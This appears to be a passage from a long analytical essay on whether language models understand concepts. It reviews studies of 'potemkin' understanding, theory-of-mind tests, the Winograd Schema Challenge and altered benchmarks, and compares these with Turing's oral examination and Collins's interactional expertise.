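In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL on 32 concepts. These were twelve literary techniques, such as haiku and slant rhyme, nine concepts from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and eleven psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing something because of what one has already spent on it).

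Each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. The models also had to use the concepts in three ways:

- **Classify:** say whether an example is an instance of the concept.
- **Generate:** produce an instance that meets extra conditions, for example one about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
- **Edit:** change or complete an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

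In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to supply the last word of the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". It then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

The *potemkin rate* is the proportion of wrong answers among cases where the model had defined the concept correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues report rates of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. (The version in the conference proceedings prints 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

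These figures are not directly comparable. A model that guesses will classify half of the examples correctly, so the researchers doubled the error rate on that task to make a score of 1 mean "no better than guessing". The 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong. The other two figures were not doubled, so the models got 40% of the generating and editing tasks wrong. Critics of the paper have halved these figures too, which gives an error rate of only 20% for each, but the caption to the full results mentions doubling only for classification. Gemini's error rate for editing examples of psychological biases is also too low to have been doubled. It is 0.09, or one wrong answer in 11, and half of that would be half an answer.

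The next table averages the seven models' error rates in each subject, with the doubling removed.

| Subject | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were worst at generating examples in game theory, where Gemini and Qwen2-VL got every one wrong. These tasks also had the most awkward conditions. For Pareto optimality, a model had to write a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating a number. A model could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake in the table. Classifying examples of psychological biases has a different problem. The researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each writer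 showed a given bias. A model that disagreed with a two-to-one vote may still have understood the bias.

### Would people have done better?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give these tasks to people. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and some of the examples are convincing. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then failed to name a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would work. It's much harder to guess how often an economics student would fail on the payoff tables.

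People also memorise definitions. Perkins calls this "information on tap", and a pupil like Benny could have learned to recite what a decimal is. If people can define a concept without being able to use it, a definition is not a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, since they would not trust a student who could state the quadratic formula until they had seen her apply it a few times.

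These objections count against the claim that models misunderstand concepts in ways no human does, which can't be established without human data. They count much less against the more practical claim that a model's correct definition is weak evidence that it can use the concept. If people also recite definitions of concepts they can't use, then a correct definition is weaker evidence for people as well as models.

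The generation task gives a rough idea of how weak this evidence is, if we treat one correct example as a sign that the model can use the concept. In 211 of 224 pairs of model and concept, the model gave a correct definition, but in about 84 of those 211 it then failed to produce a correct example. Even if the model could not use the concept in any of the 13 pairs with a faulty definition, models that couldn't use a concept still defined it correctly in about 84 of 97 cases, or 87%. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1/0.87, or about 1.15, so a correct definition could raise the probability that a model can use the concept from 50% to no more than 54%.

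Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a larger keystone set, which required a model to define the concept and correctly classify up to four examples. They then counted the model as understanding the concept if it answered ten more classification questions correctly. In the proceedings version, the proportion that succeeded rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with all four examples. They describe this as a modest gain, but answering all ten correctly is a demanding standard. A model with a 90% chance of getting each question right would meet it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

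### Models that contradict themselves

A person who makes the 5-8-5 mistake is wrong but consistent. To test whether models are consistent too, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine of them to produce five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each one was an instance of the concept.

These figures are also doubled, so the average of 0.22 means that models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases and o3-mini in under 2%. These contradictions are a problem for the formal account, in which an interpretation gives one fixed answer for each item. If a model offers two words as a slant rhyme and later denies that they are a slant rhyme, no single function f describes its behavior.

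The researchers conclude that potemkins come from incoherence as well as mistaken ideas. That may be right for GPT-4o, but it does not fit DeepSeek-R1, which contradicted itself in only 2% of cases and still got 52% of the editing tasks wrong. Either it was consistently mistaken about the concepts or it had trouble with editing.

A further test applied self-marking to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, the researchers asked it to write and answer five more questions on the same concept, then produce a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then marked both versions. A verdict counted as an error if the model rejected its original answer or accepted the altered one. On average, 31% of verdicts were errors, which was doubled to give a rate of 0.62.

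Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true potemkin rate. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the marking was wrong, and they take both as signs of misunderstanding. If it approves a wrong answer that it had meant to be correct, the test misses the mistake, so the true rate could be higher. In one of their examples, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then marked this answer wrong.

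Someone can understand cousins and still lose count of the generations, or miss a small error planted in a long answer, so these mistakes don't always show a failure to understand, as the argument assumes. Leniency alone could also produce a score of 1, the same as guessing, because a marker who approved everything would get half the verdicts wrong. Gemini scored 0.86 on this test but 0.09 on the earlier one, and o3-mini scored 0.66 and 0.03. Because the two tests of self-consistency gave such different results, the 0.62 is better read as a minimum rate of mistakes of some kind on this task, only some of which need be failures to understand.

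### Writing well and reading badly

An earlier study, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), found a related gap between what models could write and what they could recognise or answer questions about. It starts from the observation that a person who can write something at an expert level can nearly always understand it too. The researchers tested whether this also holds for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 13 sets of language tasks such as continuing a dialogue or summarising an article. In one version of each task the model wrote an answer, and in the other it had to choose the right answer from a list.

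On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the two models did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. Both models did so on seven. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People's accuracy stayed high in both conditions.

In a second experiment, the models answered questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. *The Generative AI Paradox* reports no human results for this experiment because the researchers assumed that people can answer simple questions about their own writing with high accuracy. That seems reasonable for a short story, but without human results, the size of the gap between people and models is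 unknown.

In Mancoridis and colleagues' experiment, models explained concepts well but often failed to produce examples. In the 2023 study, models produced good text but failed to pick out good text written by others. These results suggest that we can't infer one ability from the other as confidently as we would with a person, but they don't support a general rule about which ability comes first in models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also very old models by now, and at least one later model, o3-mini, was rarely inconsistent about examples it had written, with a score of 0.03.

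### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the potemkin tests on the models of 2026, so the rates of 0.55 and 0.40 describe systems that developers have since replaced. The closest study, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), tested definitions themselves by asking models whether altered definitions of technical terms were correct. Every model tested accepted the same 69 false definitions. In 62 of these, the change was structural, such as a missing phrase. One definition described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary component.

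The researchers suggest that models know so much about these terms that they fill in the missing part without noticing it is missing. Some models did mention the problem in their written reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. So a model that can state a correct definition may still fail to notice an incorrect one, although human readers fill in gaps too.

### Knowing what someone believes

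More recent evidence concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Correctly stating what someone believes is like stating a definition, and predicting what they will do as a result is like using the concept.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models and checked by people. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. Models answer three questions: whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. A later version of the study includes GPT-5.

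| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o, reminded of its first answer | | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reminded | | 96.9% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, but it often predicted or judged her behaviour as if she knew. Guessing would score about 50%, so a score well below that suggests a systematic mistake. The models may have taken "reasonable" to mean that buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three of the models, and none scored above 30%.

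Much of the gap closed when the researchers included the model's own answer to the first question in the prompt. With this reminder and a further instruction suited to the task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97.1%. Telling it to think step by step helped much less, and it still scored only 39.4% on the third question. Claude could evidently draw the right conclusion from Mary's ignorance when reminded of it. But part of using the concept of belief is noticing when somebody's beliefs matter, and the person who wrote the reminder had already done that for Claude.

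Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, studied how much different kinds of help could narrow the gap between recognising what a character knows and predicting what the character will do in three small models. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama 3.1 8B recognised what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%, and a small amount of extra training on a solved example raised it to 69.7%.

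When the researchers instead put a solved example in the prompt, Llama's accuracy in predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from an unaided 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing understates what the models can achieve, but they accept that a model may have learned something from the help. The results may also depend on how researchers ask and score the questions. Gu and colleagues had found 54.6% accuracy for the same model on the same judgment questions, more than twice the unaided score in the later study.

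*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, based on real conversations from counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising. Most of the 14 models tested could infer a speaker's beliefs, intentions and emotions from the conversation at least 80% of the time. The researchers then replaced the conversation with a description of the speaker's state of mind and asked the models which of four continuations would follow. Most models scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing.

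Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%. When the researchers gave its written reasoning to weaker models, some improved by as much as 76 percentage points, although such reasoning may also hint at the answer. The human comparison is weak. A professional answered all 20 sampled continuation questions correctly, but the people who checked the full set often disagreed with one another, and Yadav and colleagues discarded nearly half of the questions. Even so, Gemini's result shows that a language model can do well at both tasks, so the other models' failures aren't evidence of a limit shared by all language models.

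## Does correct use survive a change of context?

Consistent use across contexts was the first of the three behavioural criteria. To test it, a judge can change something in a question the system has answered correctly and ask it again. A good test includes some changes that should alter the answer and some that should not.

### Two kinds of change

Suppose a system correctly judges that a three-line poem about a frog is a haiku. If we replace "frog" with "newt", the system should still call the poem a haiku. If we replace "frog" with "hippopotamus", it should not, because the line now has four syllables too many.

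The same goes for Pareto optimality. Suppose there are only two ways to share some goods. One gives Ann and Ben 3 units each, and the other gives Ann 4 and Ben 2. The equal division is Pareto optimal because switching to the other would hurt Ben. It stays optimal if we rename the two people or mention that it is raining. But if we add a third option that gives Ann 4 and Ben 3, the equal division is no longer optimal, because Ann could gain without hurting Ben.

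A program that calls every three-line poem a haiku will correctly accept a new haiku about a hippopotamus, but it will also accept a three-line poem about a newt that isn't a haiku. A program that accepts only haiku it has stored will correctly reject the newt poem, but it will also reject the hippopotamus haiku. Neither program has the concept, yet each would pass a test that used only the poem it gets right, and both would fail a test that used the two poems together.

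An *altered test* is a known test changed so that memorised or superficial methods give the wrong answer. Most altered tests change the correct answer, so a system that repeats the familiar one will be wrong.

### The false-belief task

Psychologists have used false-belief tasks since the 1980s to find out when children realise that people can be mistaken about the world. In one version, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. A child who understands the situation will say that Sam believes there is chocolate in the bag. In another version, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The child should expect John to look in the basket when he comes back.

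Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave several language models 40 stories of these two types. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories so that the models could not simply recall the answers. GPT-3.5 solved about 90% of the stories.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) then took two of the stories GPT-3.5 had passed and changed them so that the familiar answer was wrong. The table gives the probability the model assigned to that answer.

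| Change to the story | Familiar answer, now wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes her friend | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
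| The cat's two containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat sits *on* the containers, and John looks around the room | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

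An irrelevant change also altered GPT-3.5's answer. When Ullman tested the transparent bag indirectly, by having the model complete "She loves eating", it correctly favoured popcorn over chocolate, by 58% to 36%. But it favoured chocolate when the prompt had an accidental second space before one of the sentences.

Ullman argues that a few such failures can outweigh many successes. A machine might correctly answer a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fail completely on 213 × 261. Its average would be above 99%, but the failure would suggest that it had memorised a table instead of learning to multiply.

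Kosinski replied that eight alterations of two stories could not show how often a model fails. He also said that GPT-3.5 might have failed on transparent containers because it did not grasp transparency, whatever it understood about beliefs. But his revised study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, added controls to his own test. Each story now came with three close variants in which the character's belief should be true. The next table shows how three simple rules would do on the popcorn story and its variants.

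| Rule | Original story | Sam looks inside | The label is correct | Sam's cousin tells her the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam believes the label | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Sam is always mistaken | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Sam believes whatever is true | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |

None of these rules gets all four right. Kosinski also repeated every story with the contents and the label swapped, so a model that always says "chocolate" would fail. To get credit for one task, a model had to correctly answer questions about both the facts and the character's belief in all eight stories. A model that chose at random between popcorn and chocolate would get all eight belief questions right once in 256 attempts, on average.

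Revising the stories reduced GPT-3.5's score from 90% to 60%, and adding the controls reduced it to 20%. GPT-4, which had scored 95% on the original stories, still solved 75% of the tasks. Kosinski compares this with six-year-olds' performance in earlier studies, although those studies usually scored children more leniently.

The controls support Ullman's doubts about GPT-3.5, which got many of the original stories right but couldn't handle their variants. They make the same doubts about GPT-4 much less plausible. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) ask for further controls, like those animal researchers have developed, to rule out other explanations such as associative learning.

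### Do people pass the altered stories?

Ullman assumed that his changes would not trouble anyone who understood beliefs. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) checked this. People, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all scored close to 100% on ordinary false-belief stories, even new ones. The GPT models did badly on alterations like Ullman's, but the 757 people who took the altered versions also failed on half of the alterations.

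Failing an altered story is weaker evidence that a system relies on a shortcut if people who understand beliefs often fail it too. Suppose a system relying on a shortcut fails the story 95% of the time. If people who understand beliefs fail it 5% of the time, the system is 19 times as likely to fail as they are. If they fail it half the time, the system is only 1.9 times as likely to fail.

Strachan and colleagues suggest that people and models may have stuck to the familiar script or not thought about what transparency implies. The wording may also have contributed, because Ullman's transparent-container story ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could easily take this as a hint that he doesn't know where the cat is.

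A small change to the standard story can change people's answers. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026), Alice leaves her violin in a blue container. Her sister moves it to a red one and then rearranges all four containers. Between 59% and 71% of people gave the standard answer, that Alice would look in the blue container. GPT-5, asked to predict people's responses, predicted that 80–85% would give that answer. In about half of its written reasoning, it cited research showing that 80–90% of people choose the original container, but that research typically used only two containers. GPT-5 applied the standard result to a case where it no longer held.

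### Newer models on the altered stories

Ullman's paper is public, so later models may have been trained on his alterations. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote two new stories for each of seven of his eight alterations. They tested four *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out their reasoning before answering, and also ran one of them, Claude, with its reasoning switched off. A model got full marks for a correct answer with a correct explanation, and half marks if it came close or corrected itself. The table groups the stories by whether a moved object was in plain view when the character came back.

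| Model | Average, ten other stories | Average, four stories with a moved object in plain view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Claude, reasoning switched off | 0.70 | 0.00 |

These models handled most of the changes that GPT-3.5 had failed on. The remaining failures are harder to explain. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. Claude described this as a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest, even though the flower would be in plain view on the suitcase. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. But the models did well on the stories based on Ullman's transparent bag, so they had some grasp of what a character can see. The cue of somebody moving an object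 while its owner is away may be so familiar that it overrides the detail that the object is visible.

de Haan and colleagues did not give these stories to people, who had failed half of the earlier alterations. Someone might reasonably say that Adu would walk to the chest before he noticed the flower elsewhere. With only four stories and no human results, a score of zero shows that the models share a habit, and gives weaker evidence that they misunderstand beliefs.

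Ullman returned to the dispute in a later paper with Hu and Sosa, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). They argue that the two sides have often been asking different questions. Researchers who report success usually ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while those who report failure ask whether it reaches them by a similar process. They also warn that altered tests can require other abilities, such as more general reasoning, so a failure may have little to do with reasoning about beliefs.

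### A test with only one right answer

Strachan and colleagues also found a high score that disappeared once they varied the right answer. In the faux pas test, a character unknowingly says something hurtful. For example, Lisa tells Jill that her curtains are horrible, not realising that Jill has just bought them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no in every such story. Llama 2 did better than people on this test, while GPT-4 did worse than people because it usually answered that the story didn't give enough information.

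To test whether the models were using the details of the story, the researchers wrote six new stories, each in three versions. One version implied that the speaker didn't know the awkward fact, one implied that the speaker did, and one was neutral. They then asked the models whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know.

People's answers shifted with the version, and so did GPT-4's. In the neutral version, GPT-4 answered that it was unsure 42 times out of 90, which seems sensible. Llama 2 answered "didn't know" more often when the story implied ignorance, but it did not distinguish the neutral version from the one that implied knowledge. It also answered in every case that somebody had said something offensive. Its high score on the original test probably came largely from a tendency to assume ignorance. The test could not detect this tendency because ignorance was always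 the right answer.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Computer scientists had earlier tried to build a test in which every question had a variant that reversed the answer. Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. In the best-known schema, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. "It" refers to the trophy when the word is "large" and to the suitcase when the word is "small".

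A program received one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and had to identify what the pronoun referred to. The authors thought this would resist shortcuts. A rule such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun" picks the same noun in both sentences, so it is right for only one of them and scores 50% on average. Any useful clue had to come from the changed word.

Levesque's rules also excluded pairs in which the changed word gave the answer away by itself. He would not have allowed a sentence saying that a racing car passed a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow", since "racing car" and "fast" often occur together in text. He and his colleagues believed the remaining pairs tested common sense about things like size, containers and people's motives.

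*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs' scores rose. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped create the challenge, also helped write the paper. In the only formal competition, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of related pronoun questions. In May 2019, a language model with extra training scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences. By November, another had scored 90.1%, compared with roughly 95% for people.

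Pairing sentences ensures that the clue lies in the changed word, but it doesn't ensure that using the clue requires common sense. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, a sports car passes a mail truck because "it" was going faster in one sentence and slower in the other. A model that links sports cars with "fast" and mail trucks with "slow" gets both right without knowing what it means for one vehicle to pass another. Levesque had forbidden such pairs, but they were hard to identify by inspection.

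Researchers who reexamined the 273 sentences found 37 that a model could solve using simple word associations. These can't account for the high scores by themselves. The model that scored 90.1% got 246 sentences right. Even if those included all 37, it still got 209 of the other 236 right, or 89%. Those 236 may contain subtler patterns that human readers missed, or the models may have learned something closer to the intended knowledge.

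Later work gives more reason to suspect shortcuts. A team at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence built WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 similar sentences, and used a simple program to remove any that were too easy. Models did much worse at first, but within two years the best scored close to 90%, against 94% for people. When other researchers gave credit only if a model got both sentences of a pair right, the models fell much further behind people.

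Scoring by pairs shows whether a system responds to the changed word. A program that ignores the word gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs. A program that gets 90% of sentences right must get between 80% and 90% of pairs right, depending on whether its mistakes fall in different pairs or the same ones. A pair score well below 80% means that the sentence score came partly from sentences with no partner in the set, or that the question was asked differently for the two scores.

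Several critics had predicted the outcome, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques for this one type of sentence and no progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues agree that he was right. They conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. Their main mistake, they say, was to assume that a machine must solve a problem the way people do. They had used common sense to work out what "it" meant, so they thought any successful program would need common sense too.

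Kocijan and colleagues make a stronger case that the test was inadequate than that the models lacked common sense. Their evidence for the lack of common sense comes partly from nonsensical answers that language models gave in 2022 and earlier, and those models are now out of date. They also think it possible, perhaps even likely, that large language models would solve new schemas on subjects the original set left out.

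### Changed arithmetic

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, similarly gave models familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules. In ordinary notation, 27 + 62 = 89, but in base nine, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" stands for nine, 27 + 62 = 100. GPT-4 was far more accurate at ordinary addition than at addition in base nine. Across eleven kinds of task, the models had some success under the new rules but did consistently worse than under the usual ones.

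People who understand addition would also make more mistakes in base nine than in base ten, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that a model was reciting. Partial success is consistent with a model that has learned part of the general procedure and relies on familiar cases for the rest, so it doesn't show full understanding either.

Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, mostly made changes that should not matter. They turned school word problems into templates so that they could vary the names and numbers without changing the method of solution. Every model they tested did worse when they changed the numbers. They also added clauses that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the extra clause says that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five. Such clauses reduced scores by up to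 65%.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures don't describe current ones. The reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested handled most of Ullman's alterations, which is some reason to expect smaller drops in arithmetic too. But the altered stories involved no calculation, and a model that handles one type of change may still fail on another.

### Centaur

A recent dispute concerns Centaur, a language model that kept performing well after critics removed information it should have needed. Binz and colleagues made Centaur by further training an existing language model on records of psychological experiments. They reported in *Nature* in July 2025 that it could predict people's choices across 160 tasks, including some it had not been trained on, and that it beat several models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur scored well when it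 gave a high probability to the choices people actually made.

Researchers at Zhejiang University suspected that Centaur had learned patterns in the answers without understanding the tasks. The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* describes how they altered four of the tasks in three ways:

- They removed the instructions and left only the description of what participants did.
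- They removed that description too, so that Centaur saw only the markers for people's choices, such as the letter J.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time.

Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks without instructions or with the misleading ones, and on two when it saw only the choice markers. If it had relied on the instructions, its predictions should have fallen to chance when the instructions were missing, and it should have answered J throughout when they were misleading.

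Centaur did best with the original text, and the differences were statistically significant, so it made some use of the instructions. The Zhejiang team's explanation is that a model can exploit patterns in records of human choices. For example, people tend to repeat or alternate their responses, and a model that has learned these tendencies can predict the next choice without knowing what the experiment is about.

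This explanation seems plausible, but it doesn't make Centaur's predictions useless. If people really do alternate, a model that predicts this has captured a real pattern in their behaviour. The order to answer J is also an imperfect test of understanding. Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to predict what participants did, and participants in the original experiments had never received such an order. A model could understand the order and still give more weight to the record of choices it was given.

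The first two conditions are more informative, because they show how well a system can score when it has no way of knowing what the task is. On at least two of the four tasks, such a system still beat models designed by specialists, so beating those models is little evidence that Centaur understood these tasks.

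## What does conversation with knowledgeable people show?

Researchers have to write an altered test before they know how the system will answer. An examiner who talks to the candidate can suspect a particular shortcut from one answer and choose the next question to expose it. Benny's rules for decimals went unnoticed through years of marked exercises until Erlwanger discovered them by talking to him.

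### The oral examination

Turing (1950) proposed what people now call the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Professor Jefferson had argued that a machine could not equal a brain unless it wrote sonnets because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that examiners already use a version of this test, with only one candidate, in the viva voce, or oral examination, to find out whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

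Turing imagined such an examination for a machine that had written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. That answer needs only an ear for rhythm, so the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan. The machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner then gets it to agree that Mr Pickwick, Dickens's cheerful hero, reminds it of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

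A candidate could have prepared for the first question by memorising a commentary on the poem. Preparing for the question about Mr Pickwick would have been much harder, because the examiner brought him in only to challenge the previous answer.

An invented example shows how much an examiner can gain by choosing a question based on the previous answer. Suppose a candidate without the concept uses one of ten equally likely shortcuts, and each shortcut fails on a different type of question. A written test with two questions catches two of the ten shortcuts, so the candidate passes 80% of the time. In an oral test, the examiner first asks how the candidate reached an answer, and can identify the shortcut from the reply 60% of the time. The examiner then asks a question that this shortcut gets wrong, or picks one of the ten types at random if the reply reveals nothing. The candidate passes this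 test only 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9). If a candidate who understands passes either test 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability of understanding from 50% to 54% on the written test and to 73% on the oral test.

This advantage depends on the examiner recognising the shortcut, which the men who questioned Hans in September 1904 failed to do. An examiner can also give the answer away, for example by asking "Are you sure?", which often means the last answer was wrong. A candidate who then changes it may have understood only the hint. Candidates also get different questions, so their results are harder to compare than written marks.

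### The sociologist and the physicists

In 1972, the sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. By the late 1990s he could join in their technical arguments, although he could not do the calculations or help to build the detectors. Collins and Evans (2015) call this ability *interactional expertise* in *Expertise Revisited I*. A person acquires it by spending a long time talking with specialists, without doing their work. Collins and Evans conjecture that such a person could in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone.

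Collins tried this on himself in the 2000s. As he describes in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered them. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two mistook the second physicist for Collins.

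The nine judges couldn't ask follow-up questions, so this was closer to a written test than to Turing's viva. The organisers had also banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Since no beginner took part, the result doesn't show whether the judges could have spotted one.

In 2015 Collins took a second test, and this time people with less expertise took it too. It had eight new questions, and markers scored each answer from 1 ("does not know") to 4 ("knows"), so totals could range from 8 to 32. The table shows the average totals.

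| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists familiar with such tests | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists familiar with such tests | 17 | 20 | 19 |

The specialists placed Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the astronomers, who worked in the specialists' own department. The social scientists in the last column could hardly tell anyone apart. Even physicists from outside the field struggled. Of the two who marked the answers later, one gave the specialists 25 and Collins 19, and the other gave every group between 17 and 19.

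Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik make the same point with a simpler case in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (2024). Someone who can't tell English from French might watch a language model handle French and conclude that it understands English. A judge needs to know enough about the concept to recognise a wrong answer.

The test also revealed a mistake that did not show in Collins's marks. When he marked the other answers himself, he thought the physicists were wrong about why a detector should go underground. He asked about it and learned that his own explanation had been correct ten years earlier, when he was spending more time with them, but physicists in the field had since changed their view.

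Collins's argument in 2000 with Barry Barish, then the director of the LIGO gravitational-wave project, better shows what he could do in live conversation. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the full detector needed, and that making the instrument 4 kilometres long would provide the remaining improvement. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of building up more light inside the instrument. It hadn't, and Barish agreed that the larger detector would need more light. Collins then asked whether some noise might depend on the configuration. Barish replied, "Of course," but added that such noise would be a technical nuisance, not a fundamental obstacle.

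Collins got his general argument from Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, so he was partly repeating Spero's doubts. But he still had to see which of them applied to what Barish had just said, so asking a good question can also be evidence of understanding.

### Talking about colour

Colour-blind people provide another test of the conjecture, because they spend their lives among people who talk about colour. In the experiments, a judge with normal colour vision asked questions about colour and tried to tell from the answers who was colour-blind. Collins says in Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You* that judges could not do so. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports that judges could distinguish people who had not been immersed in a group's language from the group's members. This comparison matters because judges who were inattentive or asked easy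 questions would have failed to distinguish anybody.

Collins and Evans later ran similar games with people who had been blind from a very early age. They expected the conjecture to fail here and were surprised when it didn't. They have since said it needs some modification, because certain conditions present from birth affect early brain development.

### Is fluent talk enough?

Collins and Evans distinguish practising something from understanding the practice, and claim only that conversation can provide that understanding. A person could learn to say everything there is to say about riding a bicycle and still be unable to ride one, but we would not usually conclude that she didn't understand what a bicycle is.

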